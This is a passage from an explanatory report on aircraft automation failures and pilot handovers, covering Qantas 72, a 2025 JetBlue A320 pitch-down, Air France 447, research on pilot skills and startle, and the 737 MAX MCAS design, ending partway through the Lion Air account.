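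Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. Both channels make the same calculations, and the computer compares their results to protect integrity. If the results differ by more than a set amount for more than a set time, the computer stops doing that job and the next one takes over to restore availability. The monitor channel also checks whether each surface has moved to the right position, and reacts faster to a position mismatch than to a difference between the calculations.

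Airbus also tried to prevent one fault from affecting all the computers at once. The primary and secondary computers use different hardware and software, and sit in different parts of the aircraft. Separate teams wrote the software for the command and monitor channels. The channels run on unsynchronised clocks, so they sample the sensors at slightly different times.

Boeing gave the 777 three primary flight computers, each with three processors from different manufacturers. The processors all run the same program, translated by a different compiler for each type of processor. This protects against faults in the processors and compilers, but not against mistakes in the program itself.

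Such checks are good at catching a broken processor, a failed power supply or a control surface that does not move as commanded. Airbus's use of separate teams also makes it less likely that both channels contain the same coding mistake. But the teams worked from the same specification, so an error in it would affect both channels. Their coding mistakes may not be fully independent either. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

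The computers also need protection against false data from outside. On the A330, three air data inertial reference units supply measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. For most of these, the computers use the middle of the three values, so one wildly wrong value has little effect. If two units are wrong in the same way, the middle value is wrong too. Airbus had considered this for angle of attack, but judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable", meaning less than once in a billion flight hours. The Lufthansa incident showed that cold weather can affect two sensors together.

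### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, one such unit began sending bursts of false values on Qantas Flight 72, an A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Two seconds later, the autopilot disconnected and the captain took the controls. The crew engaged the other autopilot, but the captain disconnected it after 15 seconds because his speed readings were unreliable. He was flying by hand when the nose suddenly dropped, two minutes after the false data began.

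The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It pitched to 8.4° below the horizon and lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising height. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), lists at least 110 injured passengers and nine injured crew members. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

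Less than three minutes after the first drop, the nose dropped again, to about 3.5° below the horizon. The captain's inputs again had no effect for at least two seconds. He flew the rest of the way by hand and landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast, 50 minutes after the first drop.

#### How false data passed the filter

The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong, and the middle of the three values would then come from one of them. Airbus therefore had the computers average the values from the left sensor and one on the right instead of using the middle value, and added other safeguards.

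If either sensor differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its air data for the rest of the flight. A separate limit stopped the value from changing too quickly.

But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one new average without comparing the sensors or limiting the change. If a brief spike triggered the safeguard and another spike was present exactly when the safeguard ended, the computers used the false value. Airbus's simulations of the first drop show this effect.

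| Time after first spike | Left sensor | Right sensor used in average | Value used by computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | Brief false spike | About 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a new spike | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After the new spike | Normal again | Normal | Falls gradually from 26° |

The false average of 26° was high enough to trigger two corrections. The stall protection contributed 4° of nose-down elevator, and a function that counteracts pitch-up at high speed contributed another 6°. If the average had been above 30°, the computers would have reverted to alternate law, which has no such stall protection. Instead, both corrections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, and the sidestick could not influence pitch during that time.

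The middle of the three values would have been about 2.3° throughout. Airbus had a good reason not to use the middle value, but the method it chose instead had a weakness that none of the reviews, simulations and tests during development revealed.

#### Why switching computers did not help

The command and monitor channels eventually detected a problem because they had sampled the data at slightly different times and calculated different elevator positions. The first primary computer lost control of the elevators about two seconds after the drop began, and the third became the master. The third failed a similar check almost immediately, so the second took over.

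All three computers used the same algorithm and received the same false data, so replacing one with another did not remove the cause. A more complicated series of at least four spikes later led the second computer to command the second drop.

The controls then reverted to alternate law. Automatic trim also stopped, because none of the primary computers could still operate it. The crew concluded from this that they were in direct law. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and fault messages appeared too often for the pilots to deal with them properly.

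#### How serious the fault was

The ATSB classified the fault as hazardous rather than catastrophic, largely because it could not produce such a drop close to the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed two seconds of high readings to activate, but the computers would reject a sensor after one second. The other correction worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when nobody responded.

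This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB considered within the permitted rate for a hazardous failure, one in 10 million hours. The low-altitude analysis is more convincing than the rate, because a single event in 28 million hours is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in five million hours, which would be above the limit.

The fault in the air data unit was also rare, with three known cases in 128 million hours of operation. The unit's processor probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The investigators never established the trigger. They found most explanations unlikely, but lacked the evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

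#### The redesign

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews of A330s with these units to switch off both the air data and inertial parts of a unit if a particular fault message appeared. European and Australian regulators made the procedure mandatory. The crew of Flight 72 had seen that message before the first drop, but it indicated a fault only in the inertial part, and no procedure at the time called for switching off the air data. They had two minutes to remove the false data from the computers, but no way of knowing that they needed to.

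Airbus then changed the software. According to the ATSB (2011), the new algorithm still averages two sensors but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It now also checks whether the three sensors agree and whether any of them oscillates, and it rejects the air data from a faulty unit for the rest of the flight. Pilots therefore no longer have to find and switch off the source of this kind of false data themselves. Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009.

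### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 carrying 124 people from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from the pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the NTSB's record, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

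Unlike on Qantas 72, the JetBlue A320's autopilot was on and stayed on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) both confirm this, as does JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

JetBlue traced the pitch-down to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which carry out flight control at a lower level than the autopilot, and replaced that computer. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), indicate that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the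 other. If so, pressing the disconnect button during those seconds would have switched off the autopilot, which was correcting the problem, and left the faulty ELAC in place.

Airbus said that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", quoted in Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. The EASA and FAA directives refer only to an ELAC malfunction, not to radiation. The NTSB's record describes a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. These explanations are compatible, because radiation could corrupt a value in a computer's memory and the software could then fail to stop the corrupted value from reaching the elevators. But the official documents do not establish that this happened on the JetBlue flight.

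#### Emergency repairs

On 28 November 2025, Airbus sent airlines an alert, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. Airlines had to replace or modify each ELAC that had version L104, so that it had L103+ instead, before the aircraft's next flight. The only exception was for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work.

The JetBlue aircraft lost 100 feet, but the regulators acted so quickly because the worst case was more serious. EASA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft beyond its structural strength. The FAA added that this could prevent continued safe flight, which would make the fault potentially catastrophic.

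Airbus (2025) said that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, but that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification. Air Cargo News reported that most of the affected aircraft needed only a software update, while some needed new hardware. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered by the directive might need the work. It expected the work to take three hours and cost $255 in labour per aircraft, but had no reliable figure for parts.

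In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency directive with one that kept the original requirements but accepted other approved ELAC versions. The new directive also required airlines to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft. It still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's record lists the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause.

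## Pilots who are handed control without warning, 1983 to 2026

When the autopilot on Qantas 72 disengaged, the captain had to fly by hand with speed readings he could not trust. Many handovers follow this pattern because an autopilot disengages when a fault or condition arises that it cannot handle. Pilots who seldom fly by hand therefore get control when the aircraft is hardest to fly.

### Bainbridge's argument

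In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this problem arises from the way automation is designed. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

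Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent years monitoring the automation may be back at a novice's skill level. They will also find it harder to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy input.

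Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once must decide with very little information.

Operators could not be relied on to get that information by monitoring the automation closely. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot remain effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, as an autopilot does when ice builds up on the wings. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

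If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation can do that instead of handing control to an operator, but an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. Bainbridge suggested well-rehearsed responses that give the operator more time, a short period of manual control in every shift, and practice in simulators. Simulators cannot prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has anticipated, so she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice with real failures.

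This argument undermines the assumption that pilots will remain a capable backup without extra effort, since they lose skill when the automation works well. It does not show that autopilots make flying more dangerous, because an autopilot could make rare handovers harder and still prevent far more accidents than it causes.

### Air France 447

At night on 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot in the right seat, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was flying. The co-pilot in the left seat had 4,479. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy and left no instructions for crossing the stormy region ahead.

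Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the following sequence.

| Time after autopilot disengaged | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds and the co-pilot on the right says he has the controls |
| 2 seconds | The aircraft has rolled 8.4° to the right without any input; his first inputs are to the left and nose-up |
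| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The co-pilot on the left says they have lost the speeds, and then mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the crew select full thrust and the co-pilot on the right pulls the nose up |
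| 92 seconds | The co-pilot on the left takes sidestick priority, and his colleague takes it back almost at once |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns; the stall warning stops soon afterwards |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The first nose-up inputs raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Its engines could not sustain such a climb at that height, so it gained altitude by losing speed. The co-pilot on the left noticed the climb and several times asked his colleague to descend, but his colleague did not lower the nose enough to stop the climb. Just before the continuous stall warning, the angle of attack was slightly under 5°, and the aircraft was still flying normally.

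The co-pilot then pulled up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell at around 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack went above 40°. During the first minute of this, the tail's trim moved from 3° to 13° nose-up and stayed there. The automatic trim was following the pilot's own nose-up commands, unlike at Nagoya, where the autopilots had trimmed against the pilot. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and everyone on board died.

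#### What the handover left out

The autopilot released control properly. It disengaged at once, an alarm sounded, and a pilot announced that he was flying. The control surfaces followed his inputs throughout. The original fault was also brief, with the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61 seconds.

The crew received no explanation for the handover. The flight control computers had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, using a check that Airbus had designed to detect blocked probes. But the screen for fault messages showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The co-pilot on the left read the messages aloud as they replaced one another. Neither pilot called for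 the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

The handover also left the thrust too low. The automatic thrust had been slowing the aircraft slightly for turbulence when it disengaged, so the engines stayed at 84% of their reference fan speed, although level flight needed about 95%. The crew corrected this after 18 seconds, by which time the aircraft was climbing steeply.

Other cues were misleading. The flight director bars, which show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thought the co-pilot had probably tried to follow them. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before that stall warning, and may have made the warning harder to pick out.

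The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the data became valid and the warning started again, and it stopped when he pulled back. At least twice, he reacted to its return by pulling back, which was the wrong action. By then, the aircraft was probably beyond saving.

He also could not feel the loss of speed through the sidestick. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall at a constant height has to pull harder and harder on the controls, but an A330 in alternate law can slow until it stalls without any input on the stick. The co-pilot in the left seat could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the other sidestick.

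#### Why the co-pilot kept pulling

BEA attributed the first pull largely to startle. The blocked probes had also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height. The investigators could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have feared the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said he had the impression they had speed, and he tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he also used full thrust, which fits a response to a stall. Or he may have believed the aircraft could not stall, which would have been close to true in normal law.

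The crew was probably not unusually poor, since earlier crews had reacted in similar ways. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that the crews never used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Those flights ended safely because the aircraft stayed close to their original flight paths.

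Failure to diagnose the problem was therefore common, but this flight differed in its large nose-up inputs. A message such as "airspeed unreliable" would have pointed the crew to the right procedure. It might not have prevented the first pull, which began before anyone could have read it, but for more than 40 seconds afterwards the crew could have kept the aircraft flying by lowering the nose.

### Which skills fade

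The co-pilot of Air France 447 alternated between left and right roll inputs, which kept the aircraft rocking, much as Bainbridge would have expected of someone out of practice. The accident cannot show how common this problem is, because he was also startled and flying under an unfamiliar control law.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay in practice, but only two did so with the flight director also off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management system.

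Their hand flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand and in 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unexpectedly, when climbing away from an abandoned approach, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic thrust, but in only 2 of 32 without these aids. This may be because partial automation was harder to manage than none.

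Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management system, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune the radio beacons and fly to them, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

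The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly switched off the system that would normally have reported them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
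| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembles the one on Air France 447. All but one of the pilots eventually diagnosed it, but only after following the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of them then set off this warning between 4 and 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France co-pilot.

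When Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Following the automation closely may help pilots keep their skills, or pilots with stronger skills may find it easier to stay attentive.

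The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it cannot measure how much skill anyone had lost. Its pattern of results matches that of a 1971 study, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight declined considerably. Casner and colleagues warned that their own results depend on pilots having first learned to fly well by hand. Bainbridge had raised the same concern about operators whose skills date from before automation.

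### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise, which psychologists treat as separate reactions, can keep a pilot who still knows how to recover from a stall from doing so. Startle is a fast physical and emotional response to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise occurs when events do not fit what a person expected, and the person then has to work out a new explanation. A slow failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

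Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to isolate the effect of surprise. They taught 20 airline pilots the FAA's procedure for recovering from a stall and had them practise on eight upsets in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and the order varied between pilots. The simulator caused the stall by trimming the nose up while adding a tailwind that cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

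To make the stall unexpected, the researchers told pilots that they had moved on to an experiment about spatial disorientation. Just as the stall began, they also asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale in a lower corner of the cockpit. They then checked whether the pilot switched off the automatic thrust first, began by pushing the nose down, pushed enough to end the stall warning without triggering another, and used the trim to help.

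Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall was unexpected. They had practised it only minutes earlier, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The sickness rating misled the pilots but also drew their eyes away from the instruments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from surprise and how much from distraction. The two often occur together in an airliner. Each pilot also flew alone, without a colleague who might have recognised the stall.

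More recent work suggests that startle has a separate effect. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 professional pilots fly eight short flights in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Events during the flights included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank flight display, and cargo that slid backwards with a loud noise and pitched the nose up. While flying, the pilots also did a task that measured their spare mental capacity, using digits they heard through their headsets every 2.5 seconds.

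Pilots who reported being more startled processed the digits more slowly. Chen and colleagues had expected the same for surprise but found no significant association. This is compatible with the stall experiment, which measured whether pilots followed a procedure, not how quickly they did a side task. Some of the surprising events also required no response, so pilots may have had little to work out. Both results fit Air France 447, where an alarm at night could have slowed the co-pilots' thinking just as they had to explain messages that did not make sense together.

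### The seconds allowed in certification tests

When a manufacturer tests an autopilot failure in flight, the test pilot waits before recovering. The FAA's guidance sets the wait according to how attentive a pilot should be in each phase. The wait is three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, starting when a pilot would recognise the need to act. It is one second during manoeuvres and on approach, and in the last part of a landing the test pilot may respond as soon as they recognise the failure.

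The recognition point depends on the failure. A pilot may notice an alarm, an instrument reading or the aircraft's motion. The test assumes that the pilot cannot see the ground or horizon. If an aircraft rolls at a steady rate of about 4° per second, as the A330 did just after its autopilot disengaged, it will bank about 4° during one second of recognition. After a further three-second wait, the bank will be about 16° when the recovery begins. The manufacturer has to show that it is safe to begin the recovery at that angle.

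The Air France co-pilot met this standard. He announced almost immediately that he had control, and he made his first inputs about two seconds after the autopilot disengaged. But the crew took 11 seconds to mention the loss of airspeed, and they never identified the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to BEA, a crew is expected to react to such a warning within a few seconds.

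Experiments also suggest that a fixed delay may not be enough. Landman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pilots responded more slowly when an event was unexpected or came with a startling stimulus. In Casner's experiment, all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but half needed at least four stall warnings to sort out their airspeed problem.

The three-second figure is reasonable for a failure with an obvious remedy, such as levelling the wings after an autopilot rolls the aircraft. It is the time until a pilot first acts, and the test pilot already knows the right action. When a failure needs a diagnosis, the time until the first correct action matters more and can be many times longer. Boeing later relied on similar assumptions about how fast crews would respond to MCAS on the 737 MAX.

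### What crews do now

Two pilots who swap control are supposed to use a positive exchange. The pilot giving up control says that the other has it, the other confirms, and the first confirms again and checks that the other is flying. This prevents both pilots from flying at once, and also the more dangerous case in which neither is flying. An autopilot's alarm can start such an exchange, and a pilot completes it by telling the crew that they have control. The co-pilots on Air France 447 did this when the autopilot disengaged, but they later took sidestick priority from each other without making clear who should be flying.

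The exchange also matters in aircraft with linked controls. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes a Boeing 777 that met severe turbulence at 35,000 feet in February 2023. A first officer in training was flying, and a captain in the cockpit began moving the controls without announcing it. The 777's control columns are linked, but the two pilots still made conflicting pitch inputs, and the aircraft lost 8,000 feet in about a minute. Several people needed hospital treatment.

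#### The pilot who is not flying

Airlines now call the second pilot the pilot monitoring. This pilot watches the flight path and the automation, calls out deviations, and takes over if the pilot flying does not correct them. After an unexpected disengagement, one pilot is meant to concentrate on flying while the other keeps watch and then looks for the cause.

It is difficult for the monitoring pilot to watch the flight path and deal with faults at the same time. The co-pilot in the left seat of Air France 447 turned to the fault messages while the aircraft was pitching up, so he missed the start of the climb. When he noticed it, he told his colleague to go down but did not give an altitude or a pitch angle. BEA considered his instructions imprecise but good enough for the short term if his colleague had followed them fully. He then returned to the fault, apparently satisfied that the descent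 had begun. If only one pilot were on duty while the other rested, nobody would be there to give even imprecise instructions.

#### An autopilot that disengages by itself

According to SKYbrary, an uncommanded autopilot disengagement should not be an emergency in itself, since airlines may operate many aircraft types with the autopilot out of service. It becomes dangerous if nobody notices or if it is a symptom of a more serious problem. Causes include an accidental press of the disconnect button, faulty air data, a jammed control surface and an activated stall warning. Crews should know which situations disengage the autopilot on their aircraft and be ready to fly by hand when one is likely, for instance in wind shear.

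The procedure often has the crew wait a few seconds and then try to re-engage the autopilot. Before re-engaging it, they should check for related faults, especially a trim motor running by itself.

Designers have tried to reduce unnecessary handovers. SKYbrary's *SE032* (2022) describes a completed safety programme under which new autopilots should stay engaged while they are properly correcting a deviation, and should alert the crew if the aircraft is not doing what the autopilot commands. The FAA included these aims in its guidance. An autopilot that met them would still have disengaged on the Air France flight, because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings.

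### Training for a handover

Both Air France co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months before the accident. But the exercise was at low altitude, they knew the failure was coming, and they did not face the many messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Their stall training had also been at about 10,000 feet, where the margin between a normal angle of attack and the angle that triggers the stall warning is much larger than in cruise. BEA found that neither had any in-flight training in hand flying at high altitude.

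Airlines have trouble providing that practice on ordinary flights. In most of the airspace where airliners cruise, aircraft pass with only 1,000 feet between them vertically, and they need a working autopilot to hold their altitude. If the autopilot fails, the crew has to tell air traffic control and descend below 29,000 feet. Pilots therefore have to learn to fly by hand at high altitude mainly in simulators.

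Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in full stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes, and hand flying with unreliable airspeed. European and US regulators also recommend that this training include startle and surprise. In 2022, US regulators published guidance on flight path management that treats hand flying, use of the automation, and monitoring as parts of the same job. It makes both pilots responsible for the flight path, whoever is flying, and encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. The guidance is advisory, so the amount of practice still depends on the airline and the pilot.

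This kind of practice can be too predictable. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose airlines at least sometimes had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three instrument faults than pilots without that practice. The researchers suspected that airlines repeat a few familiar failures. Landman's pilots likewise struggled with a stall they had just practised when it came at an unexpected moment.

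Varied practice may help. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found an advantage in training pilots with unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios. This resembles Bainbridge's advice to teach strategies instead of fixed responses. However, pilots in a simulator know that something will probably go wrong.

Another approach is to teach pilots to handle their own reaction. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, trained twelve airline pilots to use a short four-step procedure. Other methods begin with a breathing technique and then have pilots rebuild their picture of the situation. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* studied one such method, which has been in airline use since 2017. It cites simulator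 tests in which these methods improved pilots' decisions, but also anecdotal reports that pilots do not use them in full on real flights.

A pilot has to stabilise the aircraft before working through any list. On Air France 447, the first stall warning came five seconds after the autopilot disengaged. A pause to breathe and reassess could have helped the crew during the next 40 seconds, but only if the co-pilot had first stopped pulling the nose up.

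## The 737 MAX: an override that depended on the right diagnosis, 2018 to 2026

Like the Air France co-pilots, two Boeing 737 MAX crews had to fly by hand with false air data. The Air France aircraft followed its pilots' inputs, but on the 737 MAX flights a function called MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The crews had several ways to stop it, each with a drawback, and no alert identified the cause. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft.

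### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), the engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as near a stall or in tight manoeuvres. The regulations require a firm pull in these situations so that a pilot does not stall the aircraft by accident.

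Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an extension of the speed trim system, software that already adjusted the tail during manual flight. When the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the whole horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising it. MCAS moved the tail back when the angle fell.

MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button therefore could not stop MCAS, and doing so in cruise would have met one of the conditions for it to act.

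Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6° and activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high. In March 2016, the company decided to use it at low speeds as well. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, because the tail has less effect per degree at low speeds, and dropped the load factor condition. MCAS then relied on the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side of the nose. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that Boeing had used single sensors on other aircraft for functions whose failure it did not consider hazardous.

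A full command lasted nine or ten seconds. If the pilot then used the electric trim and the measured angle was still high, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the tail again by the same amount, whatever the tail's position. With a working sensor, the nose would drop, the measured angle would fall and MCAS would stop, but if the sensor was stuck at a high value, MCAS could keep repeating the command. A brief correction by the pilot could make things worse, because it undid only part of one command and allowed another full one.

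### The ways of stopping it

The quickest remedy was the pair of thumb-operated electric trim switches on each control wheel. They interrupted MCAS at once and could move the tail back. With the flaps retracted, they moved it more slowly than MCAS did, at about 0.2° per second compared with about 0.27°. Undoing a full MCAS command took about 12 seconds of continuous trimming, but pilots normally trim in short bursts.

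Pulling back on the column was a more natural response, but it no longer did what 737 pilots might expect. On earlier 737s, pulling back far enough triggered a cut-out that stopped electric nose-down trim. After Nagoya, the NTSB had contrasted the A300 with Boeing aircraft that had protections such as this one. Boeing made MCAS bypass the cut-out because MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling towards a stall. The column still moved the elevators, but as at Nagoya, the elevators could not counteract a badly trimmed tail indefinitely.

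The crew could also cut power to the trim motor with two switches on the console between the pilots. On the 737 NG, one switch stopped automatic trim commands and the other disabled the pilots' electric trim. A pilot could in principle stop the automatic commands and keep the thumb switches, although Boeing's procedure was to turn both off. On the MAX, either switch disabled both kinds of trim, a change also noted in the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. A MAX crew that stopped MCAS this way therefore also lost the thumb switches, the fast way to correct the tail.

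That left the manual trim wheel, which turns the screw that moves the tail. The wheel is slow, and at high speed it can be too stiff to turn. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* describes how a pilot who pulls back to hold the nose up adds to the load on the tail, making the wheel harder to move. Higher speed also adds load, because aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed and are about 85% higher at 340 knots than at 250. Manuals for early 737s described how pilots could briefly ease their pull, turn the wheel while the load was lower, and then pull up again. But the aircraft loses height during this maneuver, and just after takeoff it may not have enough to spare.

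The order of these steps therefore mattered. A crew that first trimmed the tail back with the thumb switches could then cut the power and fly on with small turns of the trim wheel, but cutting the power too early left the tail wherever MCAS had put it.

### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

In late October 2018, Lion Air mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a nearly new MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read about 20° too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) could not confirm that the mechanics had tested it properly after installation.

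The aircraft left for Jakarta on the evening of 28 October. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at liftoff and continued for the whole flight. The captain's speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up.

Several commands later, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain set the cut-out switches to off. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and left it off. He could tell from this that something in the electric trim was at fault, without knowing that MCAS existed. The crew used the trim wheel for the rest of the flight.

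They also had the advantage of an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit. According to FlightGlobal, the KNKT thought it might also have helped that they knew mechanics had just worked on the aircraft. The KNKT called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker active "highly unusual".

After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but he did not record the stick shaker or the procedure that had saved the flight. According to the KNKT's findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, these omissions made it harder for the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew to respond correctly.

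#### The next morning

On 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft, operating Flight 610. They had the same stick shaker warning and conflicting readings, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. MCAS activated after they retracted the flaps. The crew trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but retracted them afterward.

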